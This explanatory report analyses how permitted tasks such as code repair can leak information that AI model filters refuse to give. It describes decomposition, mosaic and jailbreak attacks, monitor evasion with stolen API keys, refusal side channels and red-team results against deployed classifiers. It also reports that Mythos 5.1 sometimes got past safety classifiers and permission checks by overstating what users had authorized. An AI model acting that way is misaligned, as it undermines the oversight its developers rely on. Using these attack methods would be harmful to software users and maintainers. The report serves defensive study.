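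The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it linked them into one largely automatic operation, which an analyst who looked only at a list of its techniques could have missed. But the scores don't measure whether Claude had refused anything. Most of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, a task that doesn't look innocent.

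Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company writes that the espionage group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one Chinese-speaking group, a lead agent divided the work of exploring and exploiting networks among many subagents. Anthropic presents this as a way to do many things at once, not as a way to get past refusals. Ordinary programming agents also divide large jobs among subagents, so a divided task is weak evidence that an attacker was trying to get around a safeguard.

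The same report describes a clearer example of a user working around a refusal, from a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the original accusation survived, so it isn't clear what the refusal prevented. In another exchange, Claude objected to the political criteria in a system for scoring staff. The user kept the criteria under neutral names, which disguised the request rather than replacing it with an adjacent task.

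The report also mentions criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before organizations install the fixes. We would expect this from the patch experiments, but it doesn't show that Claude worked out the flaws from the patches, since attackers can also use exploits that others have published. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so none of the cyberattacks in the report used the "fix this code" request on Fable 5.

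One case makes it harder to rely on monitors that follow a user's history. A French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 target organizations while using Claude through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program connect to a model. The activist's software switched between keys and mixed the attack with the rightful owners' traffic. Each account's history therefore contained only part of the attack, surrounded by the kind of harmless traffic that raised false positives in the 2025 benchmark.

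### What providers notice and publish

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so its reports would miss any part of an attack that someone gave to another model.

Providers also choose which cases to describe. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyze, and Anthropic describes its later cases as the most notable and novel ones, so neither collection can show how common divided tasks are. The most successful evasions are probably missing because nobody detected them, and the published cases are likely to be more dramatic than average. A company also has a commercial interest in these reports because they advertise the power of its models and its ability to catch attackers. However, the later report gives indicators of compromise for several groups, so other defenders can check some of its claims.

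Requests to repair code are especially likely to be missing from these records. Anthropic detected the espionage group because its attack was sustained, but someone who submits widely used code, asks a model to fix it and keeps the result private looks like any other programmer. If that person later exploits a flaw the model fixed, Mandiant may record another zero-day, with nothing to connect the attack to the repair.

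## What theory says about filtering outputs

Records of attacks can't show whether a better filter would have stopped a leak, so several groups of researchers have tried to answer the question with proofs. They conclude that no filter on a model's answers can be both useful and completely safe. But their assumptions differ widely, and some of the proofs have little to do with adjacent tasks.

### Totals that give away one salary

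The oldest argument comes from statistical databases, which give out totals and averages about groups of people but should keep each person's details private. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) describes an engineering department with only one female professor. If the database gives the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract the second from the first to get her salary, even though neither total reveals it alone.

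Refusing every question about a very small group looks like an obvious remedy. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that it fails. They invented a college with 12 employees, one of whom, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science. The database answers questions only about groups of two to ten people, so it won't give Dodd's salary directly. (Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the total for the other 11 people from the total for the whole college.) But it will give the total for the five women, $90,000, and the total for the four women who aren't computer science professors, $75,000. So Dodd earns

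$90,000 − $75,000 = $15,000.

Denning and colleagues call the group of four a tracker. It works only for Dodd, and the questioner has to know enough about her to choose it. They then proved that a questioner can use a single "general tracker" to answer every forbidden question in a database, without prior knowledge of anyone in it. If a database of n people refuses questions about fewer than k or more than n − k of them, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker.

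In the college, n is 12 and k is 2, so any group of four to eight people works, including the seven men. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000) and adds the total for the women ($90,000). This counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the college total ($194,000) again leaves her salary of $15,000.

Stricter limits on group size don't help much. General trackers can exist until k exceeds a quarter of n, and a database without one may still leak in other ways. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the people in it.

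The rule fails because it checks each question alone. Denning and Schlorer call such controls memoryless, and a classifier that judges one request at a time is memoryless too. An audit, the database equivalent of a stateful monitor, records past questions and checks what a new answer would reveal in combination with them. Checking combinations thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Proving that nobody can work out a particular value exactly from the permitted tables is an NP-complete problem, and such problems have no known fast general method.

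AI developers have a harder job than database designers in one respect. Database designers know which values are secret, but when a model receives a program, its developer usually doesn't know whether the program contains a flaw, let alone where.

### When the refusal is informative

An auditor with access to all the secrets can reveal them by refusing to answer. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal one of the numbers.

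An auditor's refusal to give the largest of three numbers that add up to 15 can reveal all three. The largest can't be less than 5. If it were 9, the answer would reveal that one of the numbers is 9 but not which one, so the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The auditor would refuse only if the largest were 5, because then all three numbers must be 5.

A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. In Shmatikov's second example, each secret lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from learning a secret to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can infer that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. Then it gives the sum of the second and third, which is 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50. The auditor missed this leak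 because it checked only its answers and not its refusal.

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer a question without using the secret data, relying only on that question and the user's earlier questions and their answers. The user could therefore predict every refusal, so refusals reveal nothing. The paper shows that such auditors can handle questions about largest values and, under a probabilistic definition of privacy, about sums. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for mixtures of these and other questions.

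The drawback is that a simulatable auditor refuses more questions. After disclosing that three numbers sum to 15, it must refuse to give the largest, even if the numbers are 1, 5 and 9, because the answer would have been revealing for a different set of three numbers with the same sum.

This problem has already appeared in AI products. Many have a filter that stops the model from repeating its training data word for word. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such a filter can reduce privacy, because a block confirms that the passage was in the training data. They used these blocks to work out the cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and to extract private login keys from the training data of a public language model.

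A similar inference may reveal software flaws. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published on October 28, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike describes what it calls "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". It says the safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also alert defenders to problems they can act on. So a refusal may be a sign that the code is vulnerable. CrowdStrike mentions defenders, but an attacker who submits the same code could get the same sign.

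A refusal reveals more about a flaw when the decision to refuse depends on that flaw. In the Amazon experiment, Fable 5's refusal probably depended more on the wording than on the code, so it revealed little about any flaw. A filter that reads the model's answer and blocks it for describing a flaw reveals much more. Such a filter can't be simulatable, because it bases its decision on an answer the user doesn't have.

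False positives make the signal weaker. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions have a flaw, and a classifier blocks requests about 90% of the flawed functions and 20% of the sound ones. It then blocks 90 flawed functions and 1,980 sound ones, so the chance that a blocked function has a flaw is

90 ÷ (90 + 1,980) ≈ 4.3%.

That is up from 1%, which would help someone decide where to look first but is far from confirming a flaw. If the classifier never blocked a sound function, every block would prove that the function was flawed. A safety margin makes the classifier block some sound functions too, so it hides some of what a refusal would reveal, although developers adopt it for a different reason.

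### Judging what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably recognize harmful content. It distinguishes filters that look for fixed patterns, such as words on a list, from filters that judge meaning. When a model writes programs, a filter that judges meaning must also judge what those programs will do.

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, limits how well a filter can judge what a program will do. If some programs have a certain behavior, such as deleting the user's files, and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behavior. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A filter would have to work out whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every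 program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter could approve the programs it can verify and refuse all the others, though it would wrongly refuse many harmless ones. The same theorem applies to virus scanners, and people still use them because catching most viruses is worthwhile.

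Their second result avoids the problem of limited memory. They argue that if a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy should be forbidden too when the recipient can decrypt it. But a harmless-looking text could be an encrypted copy, under some code, of a forbidden text of similar length. So a filter that has access only to the output, and not to the user's codes, must either allow everything or block everything.

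This standard is so strict that it would ban a weather report because someone might have a code that turns it into a bomb recipe. The result assumes that the model can follow instructions to encode its answer and that the filter can't use those instructions as evidence. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply to a filter that reads both the request and the answer.

Neither result applies well to the 64-byte function. A filter could interpret the added line correctly, because it contains no secret code and is harmless to run. But comparing the line with the old version reveals a flaw.

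Their third argument fits adjacent tasks better. It concerns what they call a mosaic attack, an early version of the decomposition attack, in which the user builds a forbidden text from permissible parts and a structure that joins them. Glukhov and colleagues trace a very similar idea to Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots poison a person together although each does something innocent. In the worst case, two permitted answers are enough to leak any text, because the user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and collect the text bit by bit.

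However, the user has to know the structure. A model that provides the alphabet has, in a sense, provided every forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. This requirement is a real obstacle for someone who wants to build a weapon and doesn't know what the parts are, but not for someone who asks for a code repair, because they have the old code and only need to compare it with the repaired version.

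A developer could prevent mosaic attacks by allowing only answers approved in advance, after checking every combination of them. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a system as a large lookup table, which would lose most of what makes a language model useful. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a filter to interpret every output correctly.

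### Measuring a leak

Glukhov and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which judges an answer by how much an attacker learns from it rather than by whether it is forbidden. They call this attacker an inferential adversary, who succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden conclusion, whatever the outputs look like.

Let p be the probability that the attacker gives the correct answer before the attack, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leak is

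p′ × log₂(p′ ÷ p).

With logarithms to base 2, the leak is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the attacker's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leak is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it leaves the attacker with almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by p′ accounts for this, so the leak is only about 0.03 bits. Becoming confident of a harmless wrong answer doesn't add to the leak.

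The researchers tested this measure on 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions from a set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They chose questions that a safety classifier flagged, so asking them directly would trigger the filter. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on both its inputs and its outputs. They used two much smaller models to attack it, either by splitting each question into subquestions, usually six, or with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method that repeatedly rewords a prompt. The table gives the average leak. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

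| Attacking model and subject | Splitting | Jailbreaking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Splitting leaked more than jailbreaking in all four comparisons, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. Splitting also set off the filters less often. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, the filters flagged something about three times per 100 splitting attacks on the biology questions, compared with 13 times for jailbreaking.

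The design probably favored splitting, because a jailbreak had to get a clear answer to a question the researchers had chosen for being easy to flag. In the later comparison by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, splitting had a clear advantage on only two of seven models. The leak also includes any benefit the attacker got from working through a question in steps. So the experiment shows that information can get past filters without a forbidden output, but it doesn't establish that splitting is generally the better attack.

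### A limit on the total

Using the same measure, Glukhov and colleagues define a safe filter as one that keeps the expected leak from each answer below some limit ε, whatever the user asks and whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If the user asks k questions, then

total expected leak ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another. The filter in this result has no memory, because a user can ask each question in a fresh session.

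An example shows why D is necessary. Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9. One answer gives a random digit, say 6, and another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Each answer alone is equally likely to be any digit, whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing and ε is zero. Together they reveal the secret, a leak of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, all of which comes from D. Even a perfect filter would approve both answers if it checked each one alone.

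D is zero when each answer is independent of the others once the secret is fixed, which may be roughly true when a model answers separate factual questions. Even then, the limit on total leakage grows with every question. A filter that allowed 0.1 bits per answer could leak up to 5 bits over 50 questions. To keep the total to at most 1 bit, it could allow only 0.02 bits per answer.

### One flawed function in 1,000

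Now take a program with 1,000 functions, exactly one of which has a flaw. If each is equally likely to be the flawed one, an attacker's uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. A model repairs the program, and the fix touches three functions. The attacker knows that the flaw is in one of the three but not which, so log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. The leak is

9.97 − 1.58 ≈ 8.4 bits.

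A filter that deleted the model's explanation, its comments and every mention of security would not change the result, because the calculation uses only the list of changed functions. The calculation treats every possible location as something to hide, whereas the score in the 2024 experiment counted only the correct answer. By that method the leak would be a third as large, about 2.8 bits, because the attacker has only a one-in-three chance of naming the right function.

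The figure of 8.4 bits assumes that the repair always includes the flawed function. If the repair included it only half the time, and the flaw was otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other 997 functions, the leak would fall to about 3.2 bits. An unreliable model therefore leaks much less, but it's also worse at repairing code.

Glukhov and colleagues show that a safe filter is possible by adapting randomized response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The filter passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty response. They set t to the leakage limit, ε, divided by the largest leak that a single unfiltered answer could cause. If that largest leak is the 8.4 bits and ε is 0.84 bits, t is 0.1, so the filter withholds 90% of fixes at random. This reduces the expected leak to about 0.84 bits, but it also reduces the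 number of useful fixes by 90%.

The 0.84 bits is an average. Nine in ten users get no fix and learn nothing, while the tenth gets all 8.4 bits. The calculation assumes that an empty answer reveals nothing, which is true only if the filter ignores the code when it decides what to withhold. It also covers only one request. If every repeated request had an independent 10% chance, a user who asked 22 times would have about a 90% chance of getting the fix.

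A filter that could separate harmless fixes from revealing ones would do better than random withholding, so Glukhov and colleagues also derived a limit for every filter that meets their safety condition. A legitimate user can learn at most ε plus two terms from an answer. The first term accounts for useful knowledge that the harmful knowledge doesn't already determine, and the second accounts for answers that make an attacker more confident of harmless conclusions.

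The first allowance may be large for a student who wants to know how vaccines work, because that knowledge is mostly different from what someone would need to make a weapon. But both allowances are zero for a maintainer who wants to know which of the 1,000 functions is flawed. The maintainer and the attacker want the same fact, so the filter can't let the maintainer learn more than ε. This gives some theoretical support to Moussouris's claim that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed".

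But the limit assumes that only information is useful to the user, whereas a maintainer mainly wants a working program. If an AI service sent its repairs to the project responsible for the code instead of to the person who asked, the project could fix the flaw and that person would learn nothing until the update came out. The theorem doesn't rule out such an arrangement, which changes only who receives the answer.

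### Requests hidden in puzzles

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach the broadest conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe. Their main proof concerns filters on prompts. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need to be made safe.

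The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. To solve one, a person squares a number r again and again, t times in all, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number n:

r^(2^t) mod n.

With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, for example, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. Cryptographers believe that when n is large, nobody can skip steps or split them among several computers without knowing the two prime numbers whose product is n. The puzzle's maker knows these primes and can take a shortcut.

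In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request, but the filter runs too quickly to solve it, and no filter that fast can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can hide something harmful in an innocent-looking answer, even from a filter with more computing power than the model. For the proof, the researchers define harm themselves, through an imaginary judge that can solve a puzzle in the answer. They show that such a model and such a standard of harm can exist, but not that any real model or danger is like this.

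They concede that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but the puzzles still disguise a harmful request. A filter with enough time could solve the puzzle in the prompt and find that request, whereas a request to repair the 64-byte function has nothing hidden in it to find.

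*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that a model's intelligence and its judgment can't be separate, so safety has to come from the model itself. This remedy doesn't fit permitted tasks that can leak refused information. A model with excellent judgment would recognize a hidden request and refuse it, but if asked to repair code, it still couldn't tell from the code alone whether a maintainer or an attacker wanted the repair.

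Part of the argument still applies. To block only the fixes that reveal serious flaws, a filter has to recognize which changes repair a serious flaw. For a subtle flaw, that may take nearly as much skill as writing the repair, and a small, fast classifier may not have that skill. Without it, the classifier would have to let some revealing fixes through or block many ordinary ones.

### From worst cases to actual risk

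These proofs all concern the worst case, which may be rare. The history of databases is encouraging. Denning and Schlorer write that until the late 1970s, most studies of database controls gave negative results, because every control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or impractical. By 1983 researchers were finding controls that could keep both the risk of disclosure and the loss of information acceptable at a reasonable cost. In data from 27 databases, only about 1% of a table's cells described a single person when the table averaged 17 people per cell, although a large table could still expose several people. The proofs also don't rule out a filter that blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases, as Anthropic reports for its new classifier.

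A filter's average failure rate can understate the risk from attackers, because someone who knows that the filter misses one kind of request will use that kind. Honest researchers would rarely have used the trackers of 1979, but anyone who wanted Dodd's salary could have found one easily. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is therefore less reassuring than the same rate against people who are trying to get past the filter.

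Bits don't measure harm, either. Revealing the location of a flaw in a program that nobody uses can leak as many bits as revealing one in a hospital's network. Leaks of the same size can also save an attacker very different amounts of work. If checking a function by hand takes ten minutes, someone who checks 1,000 functions in random order needs about 83 hours on average to reach the flawed one. Narrowing that list to a third of its length leaks 1.58 bits and saves about 55 hours, while narrowing a list of three functions to one leaks the same number of bits and saves ten minutes.

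The measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* captures part of what matters for uplift because it compares the attacker's confidence before and after the model's response. If another tool has already narrowed the flaw to the same three functions, the attacker learns nothing new from the repair, so the leak is zero. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with the same reasoning.

A filter that leaks can still be worth having if it makes the attacker's work harder. An attacker who has to split up every task, open new accounts and check unreliable answers may give up or choose another tool. Such a filter helps most when the attacker needs the model many times, as in a long intrusion, because each request may delay or expose them. It helps less when the attacker wants to exploit a flaw in widely used software, because a single successful request may be enough.

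## How deployed filters draw the line, and how well they hold

The companies that run these models already use imperfect filters. They block what they consider most dangerous, let some information through, and try to limit what an attacker can gain from it. Their published rules show how they classify a request to repair code, and their test reports describe what happened when hired specialists tried to get around the rules.

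### Four kinds of cybersecurity work

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
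| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analyzing malware | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

The categories depend on how useful a task is to attackers compared with defenders. The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. Tasks in the high-risk category are everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorization, neither of which a classifier can usually determine from the conversation.

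No classifier sorts every request correctly, so a company has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and a company receives 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, it misses 40 harmful requests and blocks 300 harmless ones. If it blocks scores of 20 and above, it misses only five but blocks 4,000 harmless ones. Each additional harmful request it catches then costs

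(4,000 − 300) ÷ (40 − 5) ≈ 106

blocked harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic makes the same kind of trade. The requests that score between 20 and 50 are the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, as Anthropic argued about the Amazon finding. The company calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of them.

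This protection works best when the requests that lead to dangerous answers look suspicious, but a repair request can lead to one without looking suspicious. A request to fix a file looks equally innocent whether the file contains the 64-byte mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could find.

### Where a repair falls

A request to repair code with unknown flaws could belong to three of the four categories, depending on the flaw. Repairing a simple flaw is benign. Repairing a harder one that other models could find involves low-risk vulnerability finding, and repairing one that only a Mythos-class model could find requires high-risk work. The user can send the same three-word request in each case without knowing which category applies.

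To sort the request correctly, a classifier would have to judge how hard the flaw is to find and whether another company's model would have found it. Anthropic doesn't explain how a classifier could do this. The right category also changes as other companies' models improve, as does the baseline of Anthropic's severity scale.

Anthropic also blocks the automatic generation of exploits because, it says, people can sometimes build them from a vulnerability report or a security patch. It therefore accepts that attackers will learn about some flaws, but tries not to help them exploit those flaws.

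In September 2026 Anthropic changed which searches for software flaws its filters block. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, as Claude Opus 5 does. It still blocks them from searching compiled programs for flaws, because attackers often have no access to the source code.

The change removes most of the contradiction in the Amazon case. Fable 5.1 is allowed to review and repair code, so a repair no longer reveals information that the model would refuse to give. Outside testers reported a possible break of Fable 5.1 in which the model identified and patched a vulnerability, and Anthropic noted that its policy permits this. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 over much the same behavior.

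Having the source code is only a rough sign that someone is a defender, since anyone can read the source of open-source software. But one of Anthropic's tests suggests that allowing searches for flaws in source code adds little to what Opus 5 already offers. The test gave models fully patched versions of 228 open-source projects and asked them to find and exploit a new flaw, with no hints about where to look. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The models differed much more in how well they could exploit the flaws. Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level, taking control of what the program does, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

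So blocking exploits withholds more of what sets the strongest model apart than blocking the search for flaws does. But the test can't show that the models are equally good at finding the hardest flaws, because Anthropic chose starting points where crashing inputs were already known, and two models with the same success rate may have found different flaws.

### Reading the request with the answer

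A filter that checks only the model's answer would find nothing wrong with the repair of the 64-byte function, because the added line is an ordinary length check. One that checks only the request would find some code and the word "fix". One that checks both can compare the old code with the new and work out what the repair reveals.

Anthropic's newer classifiers judge the request and the answer together. The company models them on its constitutional classifiers, which it trains from a written set of rules about what to allow and block. The first version used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. When Fable 5 came out, SC Media reported that Anthropic had trained the model's cyber classifiers on "violative cyber exchanges", meaning conversations that break the rules.

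The filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, which takes more compute to run, then examines only the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block.

The drawback is that the second stage can't correct what the first one misses. If the probe passes on 98% of harmful conversations and the language model recognizes 98% of those, the filter catches

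0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96%.

Even a classifier that processes the whole exchange can't identify who is asking or connect requests the user sends in separate conversations.

Anthropic trained the classifiers mostly on long tasks that an AI agent carries out step by step, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. This focus makes sense for intrusions like the 2025 espionage campaign, but it may help less with a single short request for a repair.

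Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on Anthropic's own collection of harmful examples that the test can no longer show improvement. In a harder test, Anthropic had an AI model without safeguards attack Fable 5.1. The attacker could make up to 400 calls per task, see when the filter had blocked it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files and exploiting real vulnerabilities, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5 did.

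An attacker that learns from every block is more realistic than a fixed list of prompts, and checking the outcome is more reliable than asking an AI judge whether an answer looks dangerous. But every task had an openly harmful goal, so the test doesn't measure what someone could learn from work that the policy allows.

### What the outside testers got

Three outside organizations also tested Fable 5.1, and Anthropic published summaries of their results. Trajectory Labs ran the most informative test for adjacent tasks. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

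They reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. One was the permitted repair. In the other ten, they divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as writing fixes and tests for them or explaining a type of flaw. None of these requests gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. When a request stated the goal, the safeguards blocked it.

Four of the ten attempts produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of them, the second model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking material. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts and ran the script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

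These are decomposition attacks on a deployed commercial system, and they divide the work in the same way as the attacks Jones and colleagues studied in 2024. The classifiers applied the policy correctly, since it allowed each request. A more accurate classifier with the same policy would also allow them.

Anthropic argues that this matters little because the attacks needed a lot of manual work, each approach suited only its own task, and the second model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic also expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1, but the system card gives no results for the weaker model working alone on the four tasks. Those results would show whether the attacks needed Fable 5.1's permitted answers.

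The other two organizations extracted less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything usable as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 files, each with a known vulnerability. It got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to write a working exploit. Anthropic's policy now permits such demonstrations, so the code that Fable 5 wrote in the Amazon test would probably be allowed today if it was only a proof of concept.

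Gray Swan also tried to get information through ordinary conversation, using 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. Its attacker got something useful for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is strong evidence of resistance to disguised or persistent questioning, but weaker evidence about permitted tasks, because the test counted only whether the attacker got useful information for those questions.

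While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found cases in which the model itself got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. But an agent that tries to get past blocks may find an allowed task that reveals the refused information, even if the user never asked for a workaround.

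### Training the model to give a safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completions training, which the company described in 2025, teaches the model to leave dangerous details out of its answers and adds no filter. The training penalizes unsafe answers, and more dangerous ones more heavily. It rewards safe answers more when they are more helpful, whether they do what the user asked or decline and offer a safe alternative.

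The newly trained model did better than all-or-nothing refusal on dual-use prompts, and when it did give an unsafe answer, that answer tended to be less dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The reported improvement extends to serious cases in which the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. The overview gives no figures, so the size of these gains isn't clear.

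A model can leak information even when it refuses part of a request. Anthropic tested its model Fable 5.1 on harmful requests, without the classifiers or the instructions it normally receives in Anthropic's app. Its answers were harmless 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one case, it declined to give the dose for an injection but described specific ways to make the injection safer.

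This is a leak through an adjacent task within a single reply. It may also have been a good reply, because safety advice can protect someone who will inject a drug anyway. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly and that many of the answers discouraged drug use. With the app's instructions in place, the rate of harmless answers rose to 99.53%.

Such replies matter less when the detail they omit is the important one. A user who isn't told the dose still lacks something essential, but repairing the 64-byte function necessarily reveals the important detail.

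### Falling back to a weaker model

Most of Anthropic's products still send Fable 5.1's blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. As with Fable 5, the purpose is to limit uplift, not to hide information that the older model can also provide.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers triggered consistently in all of its tests of hacking ability. Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that it offers no uplift over that model on cyber tasks. The tests support this conclusion only for tasks that the classifiers recognize, because Fable 5.1 answers permitted pieces of a task with its full ability, as it did for Trajectory Labs.

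The limit also depends on how capable the fallback model is. Suppose the strong model would succeed at a dangerous task 90% of the time and the fallback 20%, and that the classifier catches 95% of attempts. The average success rate is then

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 23.5%.

If the company upgrades the fallback to a model that succeeds 50% of the time, the average rises to 52%, although the classifier works as well as before. In this example, most successful attacks come from the fallback rather than from requests that the classifier missed.

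The calculation leaves out the real fallback's own safeguards. These may be less strict, because Anthropic sets a model's safeguards based on its hacking ability. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Sonnet 5 has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because all three are much less capable than Mythos 5. The same request may therefore be allowed on one model and blocked on another.

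The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model. If so, the classifiers worked as designed, but the attackers still succeeded on the model that the classifiers had routed their requests to.

A newer fallback model would be less effective at limiting the help that blocked requests receive. In a test on part of the Firefox browser with its usual outer defenses removed, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%, both without safeguards. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1 even though Opus 5 was available. Keeping the older model preserves the capability gap, but that model also answers harmless requests blocked by mistake.

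A fallback is also useful only while other companies' models are less capable than Fable 5.1. Once anyone can download a model that matches it, an attacker has no reason to accept an answer from Opus 4.8.

### Deciding by who is asking

A maintainer and an attacker can send the same request, so some providers also check who the user is. According to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. After passing identity checks like those banks use for new customers, they can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to be more permissive with defensive work, such as analyzing compiled programs without their source code.

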